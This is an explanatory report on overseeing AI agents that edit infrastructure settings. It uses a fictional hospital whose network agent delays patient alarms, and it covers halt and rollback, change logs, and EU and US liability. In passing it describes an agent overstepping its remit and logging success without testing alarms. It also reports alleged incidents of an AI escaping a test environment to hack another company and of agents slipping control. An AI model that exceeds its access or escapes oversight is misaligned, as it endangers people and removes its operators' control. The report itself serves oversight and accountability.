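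In early 2026 the Custodian reported that Telstra still had no duty to share what it learned as the answering service with others in the system. In September 2026 a Senate committee recommended that a public body take over Telstra's role. That body would also have missed the blocked calls unless phone companies had been required to send it regional figures on attempted as well as answered calls.

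### Who does what at the hospital

Bedside alarms pose the same problem as emergency calls, because a night without alarms looks the same as a night when alarms are failing to get through. The fictional hospital therefore needs to send test alarms. Suppose a small device on each of 20 wards sends one every minute along the route a real alarm would take, and software alerts staff when two in a row take longer than five seconds. Staff would then learn of a serious delay in two to three minutes.

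Waiting for two late test alarms in a row makes false alerts much rarer. Twenty wards produce 28,800 tests a day. If random interference delays 1 in 1,000, reacting to each late test would give about 29 false alerts a day. If the delays were independent, two in a row would happen only about once every five weeks, but interference tends to come in bursts, so it would happen more often. A single device can miss a faulty access point at the far end of a ward, so the central station should also raise an alert when any monitor stops sending its regular signal.

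These duties belong in the responsibility agreement.

| Duty | Owner | What the owner must arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Watch alarm delivery | Hospital's medical-technology department | Test alarms whose results go to the ward and the network provider at the same time, and which the agent cannot silence |
| Halt the agent | Network provider | A control in the gateway that works without the agent's cooperation, with a monthly test |
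| Restore earlier settings | Network provider | An engineer on duty at all hours, with saved settings and a tested way to reload them |
| Warn clinicians | Hospital's head of nursing | A warning that reaches wards without using the Wi-Fi, and a plan for watching patients at the bedside |
| Let the agent resume | Hospital's risk manager | A written decision after someone has found the cause |

The provider must keep the halt mechanism working, but the nurse in charge, the provider's duty engineer and the risk manager should each be able to halt the agent without giving a reason. A needless halt of an hour delays only about a dozen changes. Restarting needs a stricter rule because the provider loses money while the agent is idle and may be tempted to restart it without looking for the cause.

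The instructions should fit on one page and be kept at the nurses' station. Schott criticised an Optus crisis manual of more than 40 pages because nobody would read it in a crisis.

### Stop, freeze or roll back

Stopping the agent cuts off its access immediately, even midway through a change. Freezing it lets it finish the current step but blocks further ones. Both leave completed changes in place, so undoing them requires rolling back, which restores the earlier settings.

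Suppose the fictional agent limits the speed of the network segment that carries alarms, and the gateway wrongly permits it. The agent applies the limit to 40 access points at four a minute.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 am | The agent begins, and alarms near the first access points slow down | The agent, because the gateway's rules have a gap |
| 2:03 | Two test alarms in a row are late, so the gateway freezes the agent and warns the ward | The risk manager, who set this rule in advance |
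| 2:04 | The engineer starts removing the limit from 13 access points, and nurses go to the bedsides | The duty engineer for the network, the nurse in charge for patients |
| 2:08 | The old settings are back, and the engineer sends extra test alarms | The duty engineer |
| 2:10 | The tests pass, and nurses return to normal monitoring | The nurse in charge |
| 9:00 | The provider explains the gap in the rules and proposes a correction | The risk manager, who decides whether the agent may resume |

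Adding up the minutes that each access point spends with slow alarms gives a rough comparison of the choices.

| Response | Access points affected | Access-point minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts until 7:00 am | 40 | 11,800 |
| Stop at 2:03 and leave the repair until 7:00 am | 12 | 3,600 |
| Let the agent finish all 40, then roll back at once | 40 | 400 |
| Freeze at 2:03 and roll back from 2:04 | 13 | 50 |

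Most of the benefit comes from rolling back. When the agreement requires the agent to finish its current step, it also has to define "step". During a freeze, the fault spreads to all 40 access points if a step means the whole job, but to only 13 if it means one access point.

A duty engineer who takes another 20 minutes to reach a computer adds 260 access-point minutes, so the hospital may want rollback to start automatically for changes that the provider has already practised reversing.

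#### When halting does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a change can leave equipment in an untested state. If the agent has deleted an access point's old priority rule but not yet written the new one, cutting off its access leaves alarms with no protection. Freezing is therefore the better default. Stopping at once makes sense when the agent is deleting data or an attacker controls it, because each further step could do more damage than leaving one half-finished.

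Optus's plan included a dangerous pause of this kind. Nokia was to lock the gateway on the first night and upgrade the firewall on the second. Doing both in one session would have kept the gateway locked for about six hours instead of 14. Anyone who approves a job in stages should check that patients would be safe if the job stopped after any stage.

Rolling back changes can also be dangerous. Reloading the whole network's settings from six hours earlier would undo about 75 of the agent's changes, perhaps including a security fix. The engineer should reverse only the harmful change and any later ones that depend on it. If this requires restarting access points, monitors will lose their connection for a few minutes, so the engineer should restart them one ward at a time while nurses watch the patients.

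A repair must not depend on the network that the agent's change has broken. During the November 2023 Optus outage, staff had to restart about 100 devices by hand at 14 locations, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. The revised Australian code requires phone companies to keep backup remote access to their management tools. A hospital's provider could use a separate mobile connection to reach the main network equipment.

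### Warning people who depend on the service

SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that Optus told the department about the outage only after service had returned, and that it sent a notification to the wrong address. Its first estimate of up to 10 calls was far too low. A low early estimate can do harm if others conclude from it that they needn't act. It would be better to say that the number is unknown and name the affected areas.

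Optus responded better to a shorter outage in September 2026. The network failed for about 76 minutes, and 46 emergency calls did not connect. The company says it noticed within minutes. It reported the failed calls to police, who checked on all the callers and found none needed further help, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). This outage was easier to notice because it also stopped ordinary calls for about 190,000 customers.

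Hospitals need a similar check on patients. At 2:03 the ward needs a short message, such as "alarms on Ward 6 may be late, watch patients at the bedside". Once the alarms work again, the nurse in charge should get a list of every alarm that arrived late or not at all, so staff can examine those patients. The specialist on the video call should also get a warning, because removing the speed limit may make the call fail again.

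### Emergency changes

In a cyberattack, waiting for approval may do more damage than a hasty change. Malicious software on one office laptop can spread to others within minutes, and an agent can disconnect the laptop in seconds. But if the software has reached the computers that display patients' alarms, disconnecting those computers also cuts off the alarms.

An emergency procedure needs protection against misuse. Nokia classed the Optus upgrade as both urgent and "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The work was hardly an emergency, since preparations had begun six weeks earlier and it was planned to take two nights. An agent that could declare its own emergencies could exempt itself from its permits in the same way. The provider's duty engineer should declare emergencies instead, except for a few actions that the hospital has approved in advance.

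| Action during an attack | Who decides | If nobody answers within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an infected office laptop | The agent, under an emergency permit | No answer needed |
| Block a network channel that monitors might use | Duty engineer, after asking the nurse in charge | Block it only in office areas |
| Disconnect a ward's monitors | Nurse in charge, on the engineer's advice | Leave them connected and call the hospital's on-call manager |

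The last column covers cases where nobody replies, as happened when Nokia told Optus that work would begin. Planned work should not go ahead without an answer. During an attack, both acting and waiting carry risks, so the hospital should choose the default in advance for each type of action. A ward with enough nurses to watch every bedside might reasonably choose to disconnect if nobody replies.

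Emergency changes should also expire, for example after four hours, unless the risk manager extends them, because a quick fix can outlast the problem it solves. Optus had cut the time its network spent attempting an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed call. A software update later fixed those phones, but the 10-second limit remained. According to the review, that limit appears to have made blocked calls less likely to switch to another network in September 2025. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

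The risk manager should complete the skipped risk analysis by the next working day and decide whether to keep the change. Emergencies should also be counted, because a provider that declares three a week is probably using the emergency procedure to avoid ordinary review.

### What a change record must hold

Investigators of the late alarm would need to know what changed, which software changed it and who allowed the change. The following record of the agent's original edit to the priority rule would give them that information.

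| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change number and time | 48213, 2:00:14 am |
| Agent identity | Wi-Fi agent 2, using a login that no person or other agent shares |
| Authority | Network provider, under its contract with the hospital |
| Permit or approval | None |
| Versions | The AI model, instructions, tools and stored notes in use |
| Aim and information used | Repair a video call, based on call-quality readings |
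| State before | Top queue carries calling programs and monitor alarms |
| State after | Top queue carries calling programs only |
| Tests | Call quality passed, alarm delivery not tested |

The empty permit entry shows that the provider let the agent act without a permit. The two states show how the alarms lost their priority, and the last row shows why the agent logged a success.

An agent needs its own login because if it uses a technician's account, the technician appears responsible for what it does. Similarly, if a log records only the use of a valid token, such as the one PocketOS's agent found, readers cannot tell whether a person, a script or an agent used it. Two copies of the same agent also need separate identities, since their instructions may differ.

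The gateway, not the agent, should write the record. The hospital should keep a copy that neither the agent nor the provider can alter, in part because the record may later become evidence in court.

Records often omit the reasons for a decision. Schott's review could not establish why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure or why the work took two nights. An agent's choice can be easier to investigate than a person's, because the software firm can rerun the situation 100 times if it has kept the model version and the information the agent used. If the agent makes the harmful edit in 60 of those runs, it has a weakness that testing should have found. If it makes the edit in only one run, the provider needs better limits on the agent more than it needs a different agent.

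#### When several companies keep the logs

In the fictional hospital, the provider's log shows the edit and the central station's log shows the late alarms. The software firm holds the agent's instructions, and the AI laboratory knows whether it altered the model. The Five Eyes guidance warns about fragmented logs like these. Every company should label its log entries for a given change with the same number, and the agreement should set how long each company must keep its entries and how soon it must hand them over.

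Clocks also need to agree. If changes happen every five minutes, a clock that is six minutes off can lead an investigator to blame the wrong one. If one company's agent asks another's to make a change, the second agent's record must identify the first agent and the authority behind the request. Otherwise investigators can trace the change only to the agent that carried it out.

Even complete records may not show a single faulty change, because changes that each pass their own tests can cause a failure together. For example, one agent might reduce the network capacity reserved for alarms, which is harmless at the time, and another might then move laptop updates to the same hour. To find the cause, investigators have to reconstruct the whole network's settings minute by minute. The agreement should make the hospital's risk manager responsible for such combinations.

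A log of received messages also has no entry for an alarm that never arrived, just as Telstra had no record of the blocked emergency calls. The test devices and monitors should number each alarm they send so that the central station can detect when one is missing.

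## Who pays and who answers to regulators after harm

A responsibility agreement can decide how its signatories split the costs of harm, but it does not bind a patient who never signed it. If a patient in the fictional hospital dies after a late alarm, the family can sue any party against which it has a legal claim, even if the agreement's owner column lists someone else. The agreement still matters in court as evidence of what each party had promised to do. A network provider that agreed to stop its agent from delaying alarms will find it hard to argue that it had no responsibility for them.

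### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Who brings it | What they must show | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who signed the contract | The other side broke a promise | The hospital claims against the network provider for changing a setting it had agreed to protect |
| Negligence | The injured person or the family | Someone who owed the patient care was careless, and this caused the harm | The family sues the hospital for never telling the provider about the alarms |
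| Product liability | The injured person or the family | A defective product caused the harm, even if its maker was careful | The family sues the software firm over its agent |
| Regulatory penalty | A public authority | An organization broke a rule, often whether or not anyone was hurt | A regulator fines the provider for reporting the incident late |

One late alarm could lead to all four. A fine normally goes to the state, so the family may receive nothing even if a company is fined.

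### Product liability in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, however the customer receives it, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that first reach the EU market or enter use after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive.

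The directive does not cover services as such. The network provider sells maintenance, so the family could not use these rules against it merely for running the Wi-Fi badly. If the provider had built the agent itself, it could be liable as a manufacturer, because the term includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for work, or loss of data that is not used for work. The hospital could not recover its own losses this way. PocketOS, which lost a business database, would have had no claim either.

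#### What makes an agent or a monitor defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the other products it will probably work with, and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The software firm would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's edit. The firm's advice to review the agent's work would not be enough either, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe.

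The family would still have to prove a defect, and the firm could reasonably point out that the agent repaired a video call, as intended, on a network where nobody had marked the rule that protected alarms. The family could reply that a safe network agent would check what else uses a queue before changing it. No court has applied the directive yet, so it is hard to say which argument would win.

The monitor manufacturer may be at more risk than its small part in the events suggests. When a product exists to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. Under the recitals, a product that relies on internet access could also be defective if it does not stay safe when the connection fails, and a court might reason similarly about hospital Wi-Fi. A monitor that waits longer before each retry, without telling anyone that its alarm has not arrived, looks open to a finding of defect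 on both grounds. The manufacturer's best defence would be that the monitor also sounds an alarm at the bedside.

#### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as most firms that sell agents by subscription can.

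A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee
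- it creates a hazard, changes the nature of one or increases the risk.

An instruction from the network provider to treat video complaints as urgent probably would not qualify, since the maker of a network agent should expect such instructions. Giving the agent control over infusion pumps probably would qualify.

The date of a modification also affects which rules apply. When an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the product as newly supplied on the date of the modification. An agent sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major change of model in 2027, while the monitors it affects remain under the old ones.

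The AI laboratory's model is a component of the agent. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the family can claim against both companies. The laboratory can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in how the software firm designed the agent.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A family cannot inspect an agent's instructions or test results on its own. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule.

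Even with disclosure, a case about an AI model may be too complex for the family to prove in the ordinary way. If so, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can still overturn any of these presumptions with evidence.

If several companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from any one of them. A mistake by someone else does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the family, so the software firm could not lower the award by showing that the hospital forgot to mention the alarms. National law may let the firm recover part of the money from the hospital later. No contract can limit the family's claim under the directive.

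The European Parliament and Council left other national claims in place, and the family would rely mainly on these against the hospital and the network provider. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate EU proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so these claims depend on each country's law.

### When an infrastructure agent is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not compensate injured people. It is strictest about "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

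The Commission's draft examples interpret this narrowly. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but one that optimises a network or predicts its load is not. The state must also have designated the organization using the system as a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary. The listed sectors do not include a hospital's internal Wi-Fi. The public mobile network that carries alarms from patients' homes could be critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that tunes it would fall under the exclusion for optimisation.

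Legislators changed the definition after the Commission published those examples. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only optimises performance, apart from any safety aspect, is not a safety component. The next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The fictional agent fits both descriptions because the provider bought it to improve calls and its mistake endangered patients.

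The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the official text of the same law, put more weight on the maker's intended purpose. For shared infrastructure, the consequences would be a better test, because an agent's purpose is a poor guide to who else depends on the settings it edits. But infrastructure owners should not count on courts taking this view. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), but they will not bind the courts.

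An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. A network agent would probably qualify if a manufacturer built it into its monitoring system to make sure alarms get through, and the system needed an outside safety assessment.

#### The dates now in force

The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties, so many older guides give the wrong dates.

| Date | What happens |
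|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and the other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they are older |

Other systems already in use on the relevant starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that receives a new model every few months could lose this exemption quickly. The rules for medical devices may also change again. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law.

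#### Providers and deployers

The AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the organization that uses it at work. In the hospital case, the software firm is the agent's provider, and the network provider is a deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for its design, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties, which include following the instructions, arranging competent human oversight, monitoring the system, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting incidents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. A deployer should be able to name the reviewer, state what triggers an intervention and show what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

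The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a deployer takes on the provider's duties:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A designated water company would probably do the last of these if it gave an agent sold for office work the job of detecting dangerous water pressure. The original provider must then cooperate by disclosing known failure modes and allowing technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

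A supplier cannot always rely on this exception just by adding a sentence that excludes safety uses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the supplier's examples or marketing promote a high-risk use, the product can count as high-risk from the start. Infrastructure owners should therefore keep the supplier's marketing material as well as the contract.

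The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, and authorities can fine either side for failing to comply. A software firm could use this requirement to obtain information that an AI laboratory would otherwise refuse to give. The fictional agent is probably not high-risk, so the firm would have to negotiate for that information. The family also could not rely on a breach of the high-risk rules to show that the agent was defective, which might have been easier than proving the defect another way.

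### Cyber security duties under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies more clearly to the fictional hospital. It covers most medium-sized and large healthcare providers, telecom and cloud companies, and managed service providers, which run other organizations' IT. The hospital and the network provider would both have to control access to their systems, keep backups and manage other security risks, including those from their direct suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures, and can be liable if the organization breaks the rules.

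Under NIS2, any event that compromises the availability of data or a service can be an incident, even if no attacker is involved, so an agent's bad edit may count. After becoming aware of a significant incident, an organization has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is normally due within one month of that notification. For managed service providers, the Commission's 2024 rules count an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, a death. The network provider should therefore assume it must report the late alarms, and its contract should require it to tell the hospital within hours.

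NIS2 requires national laws to allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organizations. The details vary by country.

### Liability and regulation in the United States

Most claims over the late alarm would rest on state law. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, a state Senate analysis, quotes California's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The family would have to show that a defendant owed the patient a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. The family could also bring a product liability claim, but US courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

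#### Device makers' duties

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, sets cybersecurity duties for makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet. An application to the FDA for such a device must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the device's software components. The maker must also provide updates and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

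This helps a hospital find out what is inside a new monitor. It does little about the late alarm, which involved no security flaw in the device. It places no duty on the hospital or the network provider. Devices whose makers applied before 29 March 2023 are exempt unless a later change requires a new application.

#### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This would cover the AI laboratory, the software firm and the network provider.

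Under AB 316, California's ban on the autonomous AI defense, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the law does not make anyone pay automatically. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the ban a "simple but powerful guardrail". Mondaq's legal commentary *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes it more accurately as "narrow but targeted".

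Under AB 316, the network provider in the hospital case could not defend itself by blaming the agent. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect harm to patients, because the hospital never mentioned that alarms used the top queue. The family might reply that a competent contractor working in a hospital would have asked. The dispute would therefore be about what people knew and did, as philosophers who deny that machines create a responsibility gap would want.

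#### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act when no patient has been injured. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI had announced that its AI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. It said the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

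Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the suit, he calls this a public nuisance, partly because it could endanger critical infrastructure (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

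The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

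*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This matters to agent operators because AB 316 still lets them argue in their defence that a harm was not foreseeable. That argument becomes harder to make after each public incident in which an agent uses access it should not have. The claim about misleading the public should also concern suppliers. A firm that advertises an agent as safe when its own tests show otherwise could face a similar suit, even if its contracts disclaim all liability.

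### Contract limits and insurance

Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay a customer, often at the fees from the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses. Some also require the customer to prevent physical harm. Under Microsoft's standard terms, for example, customers whose use of a product could lead to death or serious injury must design their systems so that people stay reasonably safe if the product fails.

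Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the family €2 million. The hospital's contract limits its claim against the network provider to €500,000. The software licence limits the provider's claim against the software firm to one year's fees, which are €60,000. Even if every contract claim succeeds, the hospital ends up paying €1.5 million, the provider €440,000 and the software firm €60,000.

| Party | Pays | Recovers | Final cost | Share |
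|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | €2,000,000 | €500,000 | €1,500,000 | 75% |
| Network provider | €500,000 | €60,000 | €440,000 | 22% |
| Software firm | €60,000 | Nothing | €60,000 | 3% |

The contracts determine the shares, regardless of who was most at fault. The liability limit in the software firm's licence does not apply to the family, so if the family sued the firm for a defective product and won, the firm could owe the whole €2 million and have to seek contributions from the others.

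A hospital should negotiate a higher liability limit for death and injury than for other losses, and match it to the provider's insurance, because a provider with few assets cannot pay a promised €2 million from its own funds.

Insurance may not cover this kind of accident. Cyber policies often exclude bodily injury, and general liability policies often exclude professional mistakes, so a death caused by a configuration error can go uncovered. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for some other types of liability policy.

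Specialist AI cover also exists. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters. These products are new and their terms differ, so the hospital should ask each supplier's insurer in writing whether the policy would pay if an agent's change to network settings contributed to a patient's death.

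### The hospital case in court

The table shows the family's most likely claims, assuming that the new EU rules apply to the products and that similar arguments would arise in California as negligence or product claims.

| Defendant | Likely claim | Its best defence | Records likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Negligence in running its monitoring | It hired a competent specialist | Any message telling the provider which settings protect alarms |
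| Network provider | Negligence in letting the agent edit priorities alone | Nobody told it about the alarms | The old priority rule, and its four weeks of approvals |
| Software firm | Defective agent | The agent worked as documented, and nobody had marked the clinical settings | Tests before release, and reports of similar edits at other customers |
| AI laboratory | Defective model | The fault lay in how the firm built the agent | Weaknesses it knew about, and what it told the firm |
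| Monitor manufacturer | Defective monitor | The network did not meet the stated conditions, and the monitor also sounded at the bedside | The monitor's log of retries, and its design risk analysis |

The old priority rule could be the most important record for the network provider. If it listed the monitors by name, the provider could have found the danger by reading its customer's settings. If it showed only a numeric code for urgent traffic, the provider's claim that it didn't know is more believable. The four weeks of approvals would count against the provider either way, because they show that its staff had examined similar edits without asking what else used the queue.

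#### Proving that the delay caused the death

The family may find it hardest to show that a faster response would have saved the patient. *Delayed Time to Defibrillation after In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Chan et al., 2008) covers 6,789 patients whose hearts could be restarted with an electric shock. Thirty-nine percent of those who received a shock within two minutes survived to leave hospital, compared with 22% of those who waited longer. A 90-second alarm delay could easily move a patient from the first group to the second.

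Many courts require the family to prove that the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the death. On these averages, the family would fail, because even patients who received a prompt shock had only a 39% chance of surviving. California courts have generally refused to compensate for a lost chance that falls short of this standard. French courts can award part of the damages instead. If the full loss were €1 million, a fall of 17 percentage points in the chance of survival would justify about €170,000.

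The new EU rules could help the family against a manufacturer. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. A death after an undelivered cardiac alarm seems to fit. The manufacturer would then need evidence that this patient would have died anyway, which the monitor's recording of the heart rhythm might provide.

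#### Paying without much control

The hospital is the easiest party for the family to sue because they have dealt with it and can expect it to have insurance. It may pay most of the compensation even though the agent, its access and the edit all came from other companies. This is partly fair, since only the hospital could have told the provider about the alarms.

The monitor manufacturer has a stronger complaint, because it had no access to the network and no way of knowing that the settings had changed. A court could still find its product defective. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by making monitors warn nurses at the bedside when nobody has acknowledged an alarm, which would also protect patients when the network fails for other reasons.

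In California, each defendant can be held liable for all of the financial losses, such as lost income. For other losses, such as the loss of a parent's companionship, each pays only in proportion to its fault. In professional negligence claims against a hospital, the state also caps compensation for these other losses, at $650,000 for a death in 2026. This cap doesn't protect a network contractor, so the family's lawyers would have a financial reason to argue that the contractor was mostly to blame.

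### Strict liability or fault for agent operators

Neither the EU nor California has a general rule that makes agent operators pay for harm regardless of fault. The EU's product liability directive imposes such a rule on manufacturers of defective products, but it doesn't cover the network provider's service. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for a death, but the proposal never became law.

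The best argument for strict liability is that it makes operators consider how much they use an agent as well as how carefully. Steven Shavell set out the theory in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a fault rule, a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to use the agent less often.

Suppose the fictional network provider takes every reasonable precaution and 0.83 faulty changes a year still reach clinical systems, as in the earlier worked example. If each does €20,000 of harm on average, patients bear €16,600 of harm a year. Doubling the number of changes the agent makes would double that harm and save the provider, say, another €10,000. The provider would do this under a fault rule, because patients would bear the extra €16,600. Strict liability would deter it, because the provider would have to pay that amount itself.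 Strict liability also spares families from proving what went wrong inside four companies' systems.

The best argument for a fault rule is that operators do not control everything that makes their agents dangerous. If the network provider always paid, the hospital would have less reason to tell it about the alarms. People made the change that blocked emergency calls at Optus, and a rule that penalised only agents' mistakes could also push providers back to relying on engineers, even if agents made half as many mistakes.

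Employers pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness, even when they trained and supervised them well. If a technician carelessly lowered the priority of alarms, the network provider would normally be liable. An agent is not an employee, so if it made the same change, a victim's family may have to prove that the provider itself was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising the agent. At a minimum, courts should judge an agent's change as if an employee had made it. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

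For changes that can affect patients, strict liability towards the patient is the better rule, provided that the companies then divide the cost according to fault. The patient cannot take precautions and should not have to wait while five organizations argue. A hospital that kept quiet about its alarms would still bear its share when the cost is divided. This rule needs compulsory insurance because small contractors could not otherwise pay. For office systems, where a bad change usually costs time and money, fault-based liability is enough.

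Until legislators adopt something similar, a hospital can get part of the benefit by contract. The network provider could promise to pay for injuries that its agent's changes cause, up to the amount of its insurance, whether or not the provider was careless. In return, the hospital would lose this protection for any clinical system missing from the list it gave the provider.
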